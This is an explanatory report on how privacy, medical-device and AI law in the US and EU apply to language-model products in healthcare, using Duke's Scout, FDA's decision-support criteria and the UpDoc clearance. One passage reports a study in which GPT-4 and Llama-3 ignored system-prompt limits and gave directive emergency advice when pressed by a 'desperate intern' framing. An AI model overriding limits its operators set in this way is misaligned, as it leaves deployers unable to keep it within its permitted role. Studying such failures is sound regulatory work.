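# Privacy and medical-device rules for language models in healthcare: HIPAA, the GDPR and the EU device regulations

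## The software, the parties and the three kinds of law

A language model is a program that generates text from text. Hospitals use them to summarise patient records, draft notes and letters, and answer clinicians' questions about a case. Some companies also sell products that converse with patients. Most of the law on these uses predates the technology.

Privacy law governs the patient information that goes into the software. The main privacy law in the United States is the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA) of 1996, and in the European Union it is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018. Medical-device law governs software that its maker intends for purposes such as diagnosis or treatment. The American statute is the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, which the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) enforces. The EU has the Medical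 Device Regulation (MDR) and a companion regulation for laboratory tests, the IVDR. The EU also has a law specifically on artificial intelligence, the AI Act of 2024. The United States has no comparable federal statute, and its AI-specific rules come mostly from the states.

These laws overlap, and none of them divides the software the way an engineer would. Working out which ones apply requires some knowledge of the product's parts and who is responsible for each.

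### What the product consists of

The core of the software is a foundation model, a general model on which a company builds its product, usually supplied by an outside vendor. The AI Act calls this a general-purpose AI model. FDA observed in *Total Product Lifecycle Considerations for Generative AI-Enabled Devices* (2024), a briefing for its digital health advisory committee, that developers typically do not create these models for any one product or intend them as medical devices. The product a clinician uses combines the model with several other parts.

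Duke University Health System in North Carolina built an assistant called Scout for its own staff. *Real-World Adoption, Use, and Governance of an LLM-Based Electronic Health Record Search* (Yeh, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports that 2,635 users gave it 80,465 tasks in eleven months. A doctor opens a patient's chart, types a request such as "summarize this admission" and chooses a time window. The software searches the notes, laboratory results, medications, pathology and imaging reports. It then sends a model of OpenAI's GPT family the search results, the request and a standing set of instructions called the system prompt. The model generates an answer with a citation for each claim, which the doctor can click to see the source. Because the answer depends on everything the model receives, a change at any of these steps can alter it.

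The prompt is the easiest part to change. In April 2026, Duke clinicians evaluating a discharge-summary task found that the model sometimes misinterpreted doses written out in prose and added them up wrongly. The results looked plausible, and only reviewers familiar with the conventions of clinical notes could spot the error. The team responded by telling the model to copy medication entries verbatim and not to calculate doses, first in that task and later in the system prompt, which applies to every user. Wording can matter even when the meaning stays the same. *Medical Context Distorts Decisions in Clinical Vision Language Models* (2026) tested models that handle both images and text by giving them the same clinical question in four equivalent phrasings. Predictions shifted with the phrasing, far more in some models than in others. Two weaker open models, LLaVA 1.5 and Janus-Pro, scored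 0.391 and 0.046 for consistency, which the researchers rated poor.

Retrieval determines which records reach the model. Scout's retrieval step could, in rare cases, fail partway through. Because the software checked for supporting evidence only once, the model could in principle have answered without any records to support it. Duke found the flaw in testing in May 2026, moved the check to just before the model answers, and added two tests that run before every release.

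Filters screen a model's inputs or outputs. *CareGuardAI* (2026), a research design for patient-facing chatbots, has one component that sorts questions by risk and another that generates the answer under safety instructions. Two more score the answer for clinical danger and factual error, and a final step releases, refines or blocks it. A stricter threshold in that final step would change what the patient sees without changing the model. The product's maker does not control every filter. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026), a study of how AI companies disclose changes to their systems, points out that Microsoft's Azure cloud filters content by default when it serves OpenAI's models, while OpenAI's own service does not apply that filtering. The same model can therefore behave differently depending on where the customer buys it.

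The user interface can also affect a product's answers. Between May and July 2026, Duke replaced Scout's option to search a patient's entire history with a two-year window, because a full search cost a median of $1.51, compared with $0.13 for a 30-day window. Users can still enter earlier dates by hand, but if they don't, the answer rests on fewer records. The law firm Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026) adds orchestration logic, the code that determines which step runs when, to the list of components whose updates can change a product.

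The foundation model is the part of the product that its maker controls least. Vendors usually sell access to the model over the internet, through an application programming interface (API). The model name in the customer's software may be an alias, a label that the vendor can switch to a newer model at any time. Abraham and Bucknall traced one alias of the Chinese company DeepSeek through ten documented releases in nineteen months. The maker can guard against such changes by version pinning, which means setting the product to use one named version of the vendor's model. Five of the nine vendors in their sample documented a version that customers could pin, but none of the nine gave outsiders a way to confirm that the model answering their requests was the one covered by the vendor's published safety evaluation.

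Pinning a version does not make the output identical from one run to the next, either. *Accelerating metadata annotation in collaborative research centers* ran six current models five times each on the same biomedical texts and compared the labels. On average, two runs had between 78% and 91% of all their labels in common. A new version brings larger shifts. *Promise and pitfalls of AI chatbots in complex decision-making for thyroid nodules* tracked the advice of three chatbots on twelve thyroid cases between April 2024 and March 2025. Gemini's answer changed in seven cases, Copilot's in five and ChatGPT's in four. Some of the new answers were closer to the clinical guidelines and some were further away.

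### The parties

The model vendor trains the foundation model and usually runs it. The manufacturer, in device law, is the party legally responsible for a medical device, even if another company made the model inside it. The hospital buys and uses the product, which makes it a deployer under the AI Act. The clinician uses the output. The patient is the person the data describe and, in some products, also the user. According to the law firm Arnold & Porter, in *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), FDA is considering whether functions aimed at patients carry more risk than those aimed at professionals, since patients may be less able to judge an answer's reliability.

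The manufacturer and the vendor are usually separate firms, so the vendor can change a component for which the manufacturer is responsible. FDA has long held that a manufacturer who puts off-the-shelf software into a device gives up control over that software's life cycle but remains responsible for the device's safety. The agency's 2024 briefing applied this view to foundation models and acknowledged that manufacturers may struggle to find out how a vendor built its model or what data went into it. FDA's current thinking is the same. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), another law firm's summary, reports that the manufacturer must evaluate the finished device and that evaluating the foundation model alone is not enough.

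Real arrangements are often more complicated than a sequence of five separate parties. At Duke, the hospital system is also the builder. In other cases the chain is longer. *Clinical Assistant for Remote Engagement Link (CARE-link)* (2026) describes software for people with diabetes. The patient writes a message on WhatsApp, a chatbot on Microsoft's cloud passes it to an OpenAI model along with earlier chats and patient data, and the system updates the health record. Three large technology companies handle the message before any clinician sees it. HIPAA and the GDPR each define their own roles for such companies, and these do not match the roles in device law.

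### What each kind of law attaches to

Data law applies to information about identifiable patients, whatever the software does with it. A tool that tidies up a letter and a tool that proposes chemotherapy are equally subject to the law if they process the same patient's notes. The duties pass with the record from the hospital to its contractors and their subcontractors.

Whether device law applies to a product depends on what the product is for. The legal term is "intended use" in the United States and "intended purpose" in the EU, and in both places the assessment starts with what the maker says in labelling and marketing. FDA can also consider the product's design and the circumstances of its sale. The foundation model does not determine whether device law applies, because products with quite different purposes can use the same model. FDA gives the example of one model used in both a tool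 for finding tumour tissue in a biopsy image and a chatbot for discussing the pathology report.

The relevant AI law is the EU's AI Act, which regulates AI systems by risk category. It bans a few practices, places heavy duties on high-risk systems, requires transparency about some others (for instance, people should know when they are talking to a chatbot) and leaves the rest largely unregulated. It divides the duties between a system's provider and its deployer, and has separate rules for vendors of general-purpose models. The EU amended the Act in 2026, but the changes keep the risk-based approach, according to the European Parliament's press release *AI Act* (2026).

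Scout falls under one kind of law and perhaps not another. It processes identifiable records, so HIPAA applies, and Duke's information security office spent the first months of 2026 testing, among other things, whether patient information could leave Duke or cross from one patient's chart into another's. Device law depends on a product's purpose, and Duke states that Scout does not diagnose or recommend treatment. That statement may not be enough to keep Scout outside device law, because Yeh and colleagues classed nearly 15% of the tasks as evaluating or deriving something, a category that runs from simple calculations to risk assessments and recommendations. In a European hospital, Scout would come under the GDPR instead of HIPAA, and also under the AI Act, since it is an AI system whether or not it is a device.

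### Binding law, guidance, proposals and discussion papers

Official texts on these subjects differ considerably in legal force. Statutes and regulations bind everyone they cover, and authorities can penalise firms that break them. These include HIPAA and the rules under it, the American device statute, the GDPR, the MDR and the AI Act. An EU regulation applies directly in every member state.

Guidance sets out how an authority interprets the law and what it expects to see. It does not bind firms in the way a statute does, but a manufacturer that departs from it has to persuade reviewers by other means, so most follow it. FDA also uses guidance to announce enforcement discretion, its choice not to enforce a requirement that still exists in law. Firms may rely on such a policy, but the agency can revise it without going to Congress.

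A proposal has no legal force until the legislature adopts it. The amendments to the AI Act are law: Parliament approved them in June 2026, and EUbusiness, in *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026), reported the Council's final approval on 29 June. The European Commission's December 2025 proposal to reform the MDR and IVDR is not yet law. RAPS, in *EU Parliament's public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions*, reports that Parliament's public health committee kept most of the proposal and added some changes. Until Parliament and the Council agree on a text, manufacturers have to follow the current regulations.

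Discussion papers carry the least weight, but readers can easily give them too much because they are often the only place where a regulator addresses a new technology in detail. On 18 August 2026 FDA published one, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, and took comments until 19 October. It covers devices that use generative AI, the class of AI that includes language models. FDA states on its page for the paper that it is neither draft nor final guidance and does not set out what future applications should contain. The paper also does not address whether FDA has the legal power to do what the paper discusses. The 2024 briefing carries a similar disclaimer.

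Guidance may take years to appear. Covington notes that FDA published its first discussion paper on AI in devices in 2019, an action plan in 2021 and the key guidance later still. But from 2020 FDA authorised individual devices together with a predetermined change control plan (PCCP), a list of future changes that the manufacturer may make without a new application. This was years before Congress gave the agency express authority for such plans. FDA's authorisations, as well as its publications, are therefore useful for predicting how it will treat language models.

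### An invented example

The company, product and hospital group described here are fictional. The company sells a clinical assistant to a group with one hospital in San Diego and another in Munich. The company has no foundation model of its own. For each request, its software collects passages from the patient's record, adds the company's system prompt, and sends both over the internet to a vendor's model, which the company has pinned to one version. A filter checks the answer before anyone sees it. The assistant has three functions, which all use the same model.

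| Function | What it does | Who receives the output |
|---|---|---|
| A | Drafts a discharge summary from the notes of a hospital stay | The doctor, who edits and signs it |
| B | Suggests a treatment for a particular patient | The doctor, who decides whether to follow it |
| C | Tells patients with diabetes how to change their insulin dose | The patient, at home |

Function A could wrongly add a dose, the kind of error Duke found, but the doctor could catch it before signing. In Function C, no one checks the software's output before it reaches the patient. The real system closest to Function C is CARE-link, which delivers education, reminders and summaries for a treatment plan that a clinician has already approved. Function C goes further by telling the patient to change a dose.

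A year after the sale, the vendor withdraws the model version. *AI Assurance* (2026), a guide to testing business AI systems, puts the normal life of a version at twelve to eighteen months from general release. The company never had a copy of the model, so it cannot keep the old one running. It has to move its system prompt, which its engineers wrote and tested against the old model, to the vendor's newer version or to another vendor's model. A newer model may follow some instructions more literally or apply its built-in safety limits more aggressively. For Function C, that could mean a different insulin dose for the same blood-sugar reading, or no dose at all.

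## Deciding whether a function is a medical device

Device law applies to each function of a product separately, so one assistant can contain both a medical device and an ordinary writing tool. The American and European tests differ on software that advises doctors.

### The American definition and the four criteria

The Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act's definition of a device includes any article intended for use in diagnosing, curing, mitigating, treating or preventing disease. FDA has long applied this definition to software. The 21st Century Cures Act, passed in December 2016, removed five categories of software function from it. One is clinical decision support, software that gives clinicians information or recommendations about a patient's care, if it meets all four criteria in section 520(o)(1)(E) of the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. FDA's guidance *Clinical Decision Support Software*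 (2026) explains how the agency interprets these criteria. FDA issued it on 6 January and reissued it on 29 January with a minor correction.

Under Criterion 1, the function must not acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory instrument, or a pattern or signal from equipment that measures the body. Software passes if it works from a radiologist's written report but fails if it analyses the scan. A single laboratory glucose result counts as medical information, but a series of readings from a continuous glucose monitor counts as a pattern. Software that suggests intravenous fluids from a hospital patient's daily blood tests can pass. Software that looks for deterioration in hourly heart-rate and oxygen readings fails, even if it takes them from the health record. FDA accepts that these two kinds of input lie on a continuum. The maker of a language-model product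 therefore has to know what data its retrieval step can return, because a product that reads only text may still be analysing a pattern.

Under criterion 2, the function must display, analyse or print medical information. This includes facts about the patient, such as symptoms and test results, and general sources, such as practice guidelines and peer-reviewed studies. Software that matches a patient's diagnosis to current guidelines for high blood pressure meets the criterion. A heart-risk calculator does not meet it if it also uses genetic variants with no established relevance to its recommendation. FDA expects general sources to be verified, reliable and free of material omissions. A foundation model's answer may draw on training data the vendor has never disclosed, so a maker that relies on what the model learned in training will struggle to show that its sources meet this standard.

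Criterion 3 requires the function to support or provide recommendations to a healthcare professional. FDA does not count a specific diagnosis or directive as a recommendation. A prioritised list of treatments for atrial fibrillation passes, but software that analyses a patient's data and raises an alarm for stroke or sepsis fails. Patient-facing software cannot use the exclusion, however cautious or well sourced its advice, because the statute specifies a "health care professional", not a patient or caregiver. Under other policies, FDA may not enforce device requirements for some low-risk patient apps, but the apps are still devices.

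Criterion 4 requires that the professional can independently review the basis for a recommendation and so does not rely primarily on the software. FDA's passing example is software that lists treatment options for end-stage kidney disease. It identifies the guidelines it applies, shows how the patient's details match their criteria and indicates when expected data are missing from the record. The failing example is software that suggests follow-up after a mammogram, using an algorithm trained on 100,000 cases from ten sites. The doctor sees the suggestions but cannot tell which items in the record the software used, which variables most influenced the result, or whether the developers kept their training and validation data separate.

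Even if a function meets all four criteria, the Secretary of Health and Human Services can bring it back under device law by order. The Secretary must first take public comment and find that the function would be reasonably likely to have serious adverse health consequences.

### What FDA changed in January 2026

Congress has not changed the criteria since 2016, but FDA has changed its reading of them. According to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), critics of the previous guidance, issued in 2022, argued that FDA had imposed conditions that the statute did not contain. These critics included the current chairman of the Senate health committee. In *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (2026), Gonzalez and Newberger note that FDA made the 2026 revisions without seeking public comment, which they call unusual for changes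 of this size.

The biggest change concerns software that gives the doctor a single answer. Such software still fails criterion 3 and is a device, but FDA now says it will not enforce the device requirements if only one option is clinically appropriate and the function meets the other criteria. Its examples include software that recommends a specific antibiotic based on a patient's symptoms, recent hospital stays and past antibiotic use, and software that predicts the risk of future heart problems. FDA can withdraw this enforcement discretion.

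The guidance does not define when only one option is clinically appropriate. This is a problem for language models, which may offer one treatment for a case and later offer three for the same case. The closest example is software that suggests diagnoses from symptoms, vital signs and laboratory values, and it may present several, or just one when the alternatives are highly improbable. A maker relying on this example would need evidence that its model suggests a single diagnosis only in such cases.

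In another new FDA example, software takes a radiologist's written findings and proposes a summary for the report, including a specific diagnostic recommendation based on clinical guidelines. A professional should review, revise and finalise the summary. The software must not analyse the image itself or base the diagnosis on information that cannot be traced to well-understood and accepted sources. *The FDA's 2026 Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Guidance Update*, a commentary by the consultancy Hardian Health, calls this the example most relevant to language models.

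FDA used to count a time-critical purpose against a function under both criterion 3 and criterion 4, but now counts it only under criterion 4. The change gives urgent software little relief, because the new enforcement discretion covers only a failure of criterion 3. A tool that predicts heart problems over the next 24 hours therefore remains under FDA's oversight, while one that predicts them over a longer period may not. In the transcript of FDA's 11 March town hall, *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (2026), an FDA official added that not every 24-hour prediction fails criterion 4. The result depends on whether the doctor has time to consider the basis for the advice, and use in intensive care does not settle the matter either.

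### Independent review when nobody can inspect the reasoning

Criterion 4 is the hardest for a language model to meet, because nobody can reliably trace from a model's parameters why it produced a particular recommendation. Asked about this at the town hall, FDA said that a function built on a language model may still meet the criterion if it sufficiently enables the professional to review the basis for its recommendations.

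The guidance recommends giving the doctor labelling that describes the intended users and patients, the inputs the software needs, and how the developers built and validated it, including the data and the results of clinical studies. Each output should come with the relevant facts about the patient and a note of anything missing or unexpected. FDA expects adequate background in plain language even if the software is complex or proprietary. The 2026 version adds a warning against information overload and recommends that the maker put the most relevant information first, with the detail behind it.

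A maker can provide most of this without looking inside the model, except for the description of the data when the model's vendor does not disclose its training material. FDA also wants the doctor to understand how the logic applied to this particular patient. How well the doctor can do this depends heavily on the product's design. If the software retrieves a guideline, shows the passage and lists the facts in the record that match it, the doctor can check the recommendation without knowing how the model produced it. If the model answers from its training alone, the doctor has only the answer and perhaps a generated explanation, which may not reflect how the model arrived at the advice.

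Citations alone may not be enough to keep software from being classed as a device. In another of FDA's examples, software ranks depression treatments using a database of clinical studies and shows the doctor which parts of the patient's record it used. FDA still classes it as a device because the doctor cannot open the full study reports or see which studies best match the patient.

Doctors also tend to over-rely on automated suggestions, especially under time pressure, which FDA calls automation bias. FDA may ask for usability testing if it doubts that doctors can really review the basis for a suggestion, but the official at the town hall said the agency had no specific recommendations for that testing. A maker that is unsure can ask FDA for a formal determination through a 513(g) request.

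### The European test

The MDR's definition of a device covers software that its manufacturer intends for diagnosis, prevention, monitoring, prediction, prognosis, treatment or alleviation of disease, among other medical purposes. The main guidance on applying this definition to software is *Guidance on Qualification and Classification of Software in Regulation (EU) 2017/745* (MDCG 2019-11, revised 2025), from the Medical Device Coordination Group. The group is made up of member state representatives, and only the Court of Justice can give a binding interpretation. Sobande (2025), in *European Revision of Primary Software Guidance (MDCG 2019-11 Revision 1)*, found that the June 2025 revision clarified the guidance but made no substantive changes.

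For software that does not control or accompany another device, the guidance sets out three questions. One is whether the software does more with data than store, archive, communicate or losslessly compress them, or run a simple search. Simple search means retrieving records by matching labels such as a date or a name. A search that uses natural language processing does not count as simple if it contributes to a medical purpose, so a language model that searches a patient's chart for a doctor can easily go beyond simple search.

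The software must also act for the benefit of individual patients. A medical atlas does not, and neither does software that provides a generic treatment pathway or gathers population data for research.

Finally, the software must have a medical purpose. The leading case is the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment of the Court (Fourth Chamber) of 7 December 2017* (2017), usually called *Snitem* after the French trade association that brought it. France required national certification for software that helps doctors prescribe. Snitem and Philips France argued that some of this software was already a medical device, and that a member state could not require further certification for a product bearing the CE mark, which shows that a device meets EU requirements. The Court held that the purpose defined by the manufacturer must be specifically medical, and that use in a medical setting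 is not enough. Software meets that test if it compares a patient's data with the drugs a doctor is considering to detect contraindications, interactions or excessive doses. Software that only stores records or only displays the contraindications listed in a drug's instructions does not.

The Court was interpreting the directive that preceded the MDR, but the 2025 guidance takes much the same approach. Under both the ruling and the guidance, software can be a device without acting on the body, and the device rules cover only the modules of a larger product that have a medical purpose. The Medical Device Coordination Group adds that the risk of harm does not affect whether software is a device.

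The United States and the EU treat drug-interaction alerts differently. In the United States, software that uses up-to-date drug labelling to warn a doctor about interactions between a patient's drugs is one of FDA's standard examples of decision support that is not a device, provided that the doctor can review the basis for the warning. In the EU, such software is a device under the *Snitem* judgment. More generally, European guidance treats decision support that combines medical knowledge with a patient's data to recommend diagnosis or treatment as a device, even if a doctor can check the basis for the recommendation. A tool that presents guideline passages and a list of options can therefore need a CE mark in the EU but no FDA authorisation in the United States.

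### Scribes and summarisers

An ambient scribe records a consultation, transcribes it and drafts the clinical note. FDA's guidance contains no example of one, so its status in the United States has to be inferred from the nearest cases. A scribe that only turns a conversation into a draft for the doctor to sign can reasonably be considered documentation with no diagnostic or therapeutic purpose. *How to bring generative AI to oncology practice* takes this view and places the boundary where the software writes discrete data into the record or proposes orders that staff can carry out. This is the paper's interpretation, not FDA's, and it puts entering a recorded blood pressure in the right field on the same side of the boundary as proposing chemotherapy, though the two seem very different.

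The microphone raises a separate problem because criterion 1 rules out software that processes signals. When asked at the town hall, FDA said that software that analyses voice characteristics in a short recording to make mental-health recommendations would likely fail criteria 1 and 2. The same objection should not apply to an ordinary scribe, which uses the sound to recover the words and does not measure anything about the patient's body. It would apply if the maker added a feature that detected signs of depression in the patient's tone.

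EU guidance lists speech-to-text among communication systems, which are normally not devices, but classes a dementia-detecting extension for an ordinary voice recorder as a device. An AI scribe that selects, condenses and reorganises what is said falls between these cases. Under the guidance, software that creates or modifies medical information may be a device if it does so for a medical purpose. A maker can argue that the scribe's purpose is record-keeping. An authority could answer that choosing which symptoms belong in the note is a clinical judgement, and the guidance does not clearly resolve the question.

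Tools that summarise existing records raise the same question in Europe. They are in a better position in the United States, because FDA lists patient data reports and summaries, such as discharge papers, among the outputs that satisfy criterion 3. This helps only while the product does nothing but summarise, and Scout's users at Duke used it for more than summaries. A product with an open text box needs either limits on what it will answer or an intended use wide enough to cover what doctors ask.

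### General chatbots and their disclaimers

Many people ask clinical questions of chatbots whose terms rule out clinical use. In *Artificial intelligence and clinical reasoning*, an interview study, trainees in general practice in Germany described asking language models for differential diagnoses, partly to check for anything they had overlooked. Patients do this too. In January 2026 OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, which lets users upload health records and get help understanding test results. According to its website, the product is "not intended for diagnosis or treatment".

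The Petrie-Flom Center's *Health AI Chatbots are Legally Medical Devices* (2026), an article by a student fellow and a law student at Harvard, argues that this statement should not settle the matter. FDA can also consider a product's design and, according to the article, what the maker knows about how customers use it. OpenAI acknowledges that people routinely ask its original chatbot about their health. The article argues that if OpenAI leaves out safeguards that would stop users from seeking a diagnosis, the omission is itself a feature of the design.

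There is a reasonable case that a general product does not become a device because some buyers put it to medical use, since intended use is supposed to describe the maker's purpose. EU law comes close to this position, as a recital that the Court relied on in *Snitem* states that general-purpose software is not a medical device even when used in a healthcare setting. The MDR also gives the maker's own words more weight than FDA's approach does, since it defines intended purpose by the label, instructions, promotional material and statements, and the clinical evaluation. But promotional material can undermine a disclaimer. *New regulatory thinking is needed for AI-based personalised drug and cell therapies*, a 2024 article, concluded that chatbots that claim to give patients medical advice were probably on the EU market illegally. *A future role for health applications of large language models*,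 a review article, calls on regulators to enforce the safety standards for such products.

Much of the disagreement is about whether failing to block a known use is evidence of intending it. One experiment bears on how well a maker could block such a use. In *Large language model non-compliance with FDA guidance for clinical decision support devices*, Weissman, Mankowitz and Kanter (2024) tested the May 2024 versions of GPT-4 and Llama-3. They opened each conversation with rules stating that FDA had not authorised the model as a device, that it could only support a professional's judgement, and that giving a specific directive would break its terms, especially in an emergency. They then asked about preventive care, about an emergency such as cardiac arrest or an opioid overdose, and finally again as a desperate intern who did not know what to do. They used five specialties and ran each set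 of requests five times per model.

| Request | GPT-4: device-like answers | Llama-3: device-like answers |
|---|---|---|
| Preventive care | 0% | 0% |
| Emergency | 100% | 52% |
| Desperate intern | 80% | 36% |

The zeros for preventive care reflect only the final text. In four runs, Llama-3 first displayed device-like advice and then replaced it with a refusal. The models broke the legal instruction, but all their advice was clinically appropriate. The published version, *Unregulated large language models produce medical device-like output* (2025), concludes that the results suggest a need for regulation if hospitals formally adopt such models.

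The study is small, with 25 answers behind each figure, and both models are more than two years old. It does not show that either model was legally a device, because legal status depends on intended use and the researchers measured outputs. It does suggest that a maker cannot rely on a paragraph in the system prompt to keep a product inside the American exclusion. This also complicates the Harvard paper's argument. If a failed safeguard counted as evidence of intent, a maker that tried to prevent medical use and failed would be in much the same position as one that never tried.

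A vendor's disclaimer does not protect a company that builds a clinical product on the vendor's model, because the company's own claims determine the product's intended use.

### The three functions in San Diego and Munich

| Function | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| A: drafts a discharge summary for the doctor | Probably not a device | Uncertain |
| B: suggests a treatment to the doctor | Device as designed, but a narrower version could fall outside | Device |
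| C: tells patients how to change their insulin dose | Device | Device |

Function C is the easiest to classify. FDA's examples of devices include software that calculates a diabetic patient's mealtime insulin dose from carbohydrate intake, blood glucose and expected activity. Such software fails criterion 3 because it is for the patient, and criterion 4 because the decision is time-critical. The European guidance also lists software that recommends insulin doses to a patient, whether the patient uses a pump, a pen or a syringe.

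Function B is a device in Munich because it recommends treatment for a particular patient, even though the doctor is free to reject the suggestion. In San Diego it fails criterion 3 because it proposes one treatment, and FDA's new leniency toward single recommendations applies only when no other option is appropriate. A hospital-wide tool will also be used in emergencies, which counts against it under criterion 4. The company could redesign the American version to list options for non-urgent conditions and show the guideline passage and matching facts from the patient's record for each one. It would have to keep monitor readings and images out of the retrieved material, and test whether the model stays within these limits when a hurried doctor pushes it to exceed them. Even then, it would be prudent to submit a 513(g) request before launch.

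Function A resembles one of FDA's examples of software that is not a device, a tool that gathers possible care instructions, medication needs and follow-up to help a professional assemble discharge papers. Function A should also fall outside the US definition of a device if the doctor can trace each statement to the notes. The case for this is weaker if the summary adds a diagnosis or treatment that the notes do not contain.

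In Munich, Function A does more than store data and concerns one patient, so whether it is a medical device depends on its purpose. If the company presents it as a way of writing up decisions that doctors have already made, it can fairly argue that the purpose is not medical. It loses that argument if its brochure promises to catch problems the doctors missed. The design matters too, because software that adds up a patient's doses is calculating medical information, whereas software that copies the entries word for word is closer to clerical work. An instruction like Duke's, to copy medication entries verbatim, would therefore help the company here too.

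Function A may not be a device, but it shares a model and an interface with Functions B and C, which are. In the EU, the manufacturer must mark the boundary between device and non-device modules and show that the combination is safe. The FDA can assess how a product's other functions affect the safety and effectiveness of the device function. The company will therefore have to account for Function A in its files on B and C.

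## Getting a device function authorised in the United States

As designed, Functions B and C count as devices under American law, so the company cannot sell them to the San Diego hospital until FDA authorises them. How much work this takes depends on how risky the function is and whether a similar device is already on the market.

### Classes and routes

FDA places every type of device in one of three classes. Class I covers low-risk devices such as tongue depressors, most of which need no application. Class II covers moderate-risk devices, and FDA can set special controls for each type, such as a performance standard or a required test. Class III covers the highest-risk devices, such as implanted pacemakers, which normally need premarket approval. To get this approval, the manufacturer must show from its own evidence, usually including clinical trials, that the device is safe and effective.

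Most class II devices go through a 510(k), a submission to FDA showing that the new device is substantially equivalent to one already legally on the market, known as the predicate. The two must have the same intended use. Their technology can differ if the differences raise no new kinds of questions about safety or effectiveness and the data show that the new device performs as well. Because the 510(k) is a comparison, a manufacturer with a close predicate may not need a clinical study.

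A device with no predicate falls into class III automatically, even if its risk is low. The De Novo route lets the manufacturer ask FDA to place the device in class I or II instead. If FDA agrees, it creates a new device type with its own controls, and later manufacturers can use the device as their predicate.

Almost all AI devices take the 510(k) route. AuntMinnie's *Radiology dominates thirty years of FDA AI device approvals* reports that 1,376 of 1,430 devices counted on FDA's public list had done so. Innolitics' *Q2 2026 AI/ML FDA Clearances and De Novos*, a review by a consultancy that prepares FDA submissions, reports 86 AI authorisations that quarter, only two of them De Novo. Median review times were 29 or 170.5 days depending on the route, and a De Novo could take more than a year.

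### What a software submission contains

In its 2023 guidance on device software, FDA asks for more documentation when a software failure could kill or seriously injure someone, for example by causing a wrong insulin dose. The manufacturer describes the software and its architecture, lists each hazard with the measure that controls it, and links every requirement to a design element and a test. It also reports the test results, the known bugs and the protections against cyberattack. If user errors could cause harm, FDA expects human factors testing, in which representative users try the critical tasks.

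For a language-model product, the architecture includes the system prompt, the retrieval step, the filter and the pinned model version. These are harder to test than ordinary code. FDA acknowledges, as quoted in RAPS's *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices*, that methods built for bounded inputs and fixed outputs may not suit generative devices, whose answers vary between runs and with the wording of the input.

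A firm seeking authorisation also needs a working quality system. Since 2 February 2026, the Quality Management System Regulation has set the requirements, replacing most of FDA's older text with the international standard ISO 13485. It covers how the firm designs, tests and changes its products, handles complaints and controls its suppliers. Where it applies, the standard's purchasing clause calls for a written agreement that a supplier will tell the firm about relevant changes before making them. A small company may struggle to get a foundation-model vendor to agree to this.

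### UpDoc

The closest precedent for Function C is UpDoc, an app that helps adults with type 2 diabetes manage their insulin. FDA received the 510(k) on 29 September 2025 and cleared it 85 days later, on 23 December, according to its entry in FDA's *510(k) Premarket Notification* database. UpDoc is a class II device under the heading "Calculator, Drug Dose", although that heading falls under a regulation on calculators for predicting lung function.

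A clinician uses a web portal to set the type of insulin, the starting and maximum doses, the rules for adjusting them and the blood-glucose targets, along with instructions for low or high readings. At home, the patient reports glucose, meals, symptoms and doses taken by typing, speaking or connecting a glucose meter. The cloud software, made up of a Conversation Service and a Clinical Service, calculates the insulin instructions from the clinician's settings. According to *The FDA Cleared Its First Patient-Facing LLM*, a commentary by the law firm Steptoe, the language model handles the conversation, and the dose is set by a locked, deterministic algorithm, which always gives the same dose for the same inputs.

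The predicate was the d-Nav System, which also recommends insulin doses to people with type 2 diabetes on a clinician's prescription. FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary* treats the two devices' intended use, users, settings and prescription status as the same. The only difference in its comparison table is the list of supported insulins, and the table does not mention the conversational part.

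The evidence was modest for a product that tells people how much insulin to take, and the clinical studies section of the summary is marked "Not applicable". UpDoc supplied human factors studies with clinicians and with patients of varying technical experience, and FDA concluded that both groups could use the app without errors that would compromise safety. The software file covered requirements, risk analysis, testing and cybersecurity. FDA's reviewers assigned the software a "major level of concern", a category from the agency's 2005 software guidance, because it gives dosing advice.

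The product's history includes a randomised trial at Stanford, which tested a voice assistant for managing insulin prescriptions between March 2021 and December 2022, according to Innolitics' *First FDA-Cleared AI Agent and LLM Enabled Device Confirmed* (2026). In early 2024 the company was describing a product that used several language models, including GPT-4. FDA's summary does not rely on the trial, and the software had probably changed a good deal since.

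The company announced the clearance on 25 June 2026 as the first for medical software with patient-facing language models. McGuireWoods' *A Pathway for Clinical AI Developers Opens* attributes that description to the company. FDA's summary never uses the term "language model". It gives no model name, version or prompt, and no figures for how accurately the Conversation Service records what patients say. The missing accuracy figures matter because Innolitics argues that the main danger in such a design is a model that passes the wrong facts to the dosing rules. If a patient says 115 and the software records 150, correct rules will still give the wrong dose.

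The clearance shows that a dosing device with a conversational front end can avoid the De Novo route, at least when a clinician sets the treatment plan and fixed rules calculate the dose. FDA required the future changes it authorised in advance to preserve those rules. The clearance is not a precedent for software in which the model chooses the dose. Innolitics expects that open-ended diagnosis or autonomous choice of therapy would raise different safety questions and might require a De Novo.

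### Generative devices since UpDoc

By September 2026, FDA had authorised more than 1,500 devices with an AI component but none that was "generative AI-enabled", a spokesperson for its parent department told MedTech Dive. In the same article, UpDoc's chief executive praised FDA's discussion paper.

Both claims can be true. FDA's 2024 briefing defined a generative AI-enabled device as one in which generative models are integral, so the agency may not count a product that uses fixed rules to set the dose. Neither FDA nor the department has publicly explained the discrepancy, so a company that cites UpDoc as proof that FDA has accepted language models is relying on an interpretation the agency has not endorsed.

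Several products are at an earlier stage. FDA has granted breakthrough designation to Cognita's generative model for chest X-rays, which assesses the image and then writes a radiology report (Hall, 2026, *Generative Vision Language Model for Chest X-Ray Gets FDA's Breakthrough Device Designation*). The designation brings closer contact with FDA reviewers and priority review, but does not allow a company to sell the device. Aidoc's First Read, which also drafts report text, has the same status. It shares its underlying architecture with a triage application that FDA has cleared (AuntMinnie, *FDA grants Aidoc Breakthrough Device Designation for chest x-ray AI*), but that clearance did not extend to text generation.

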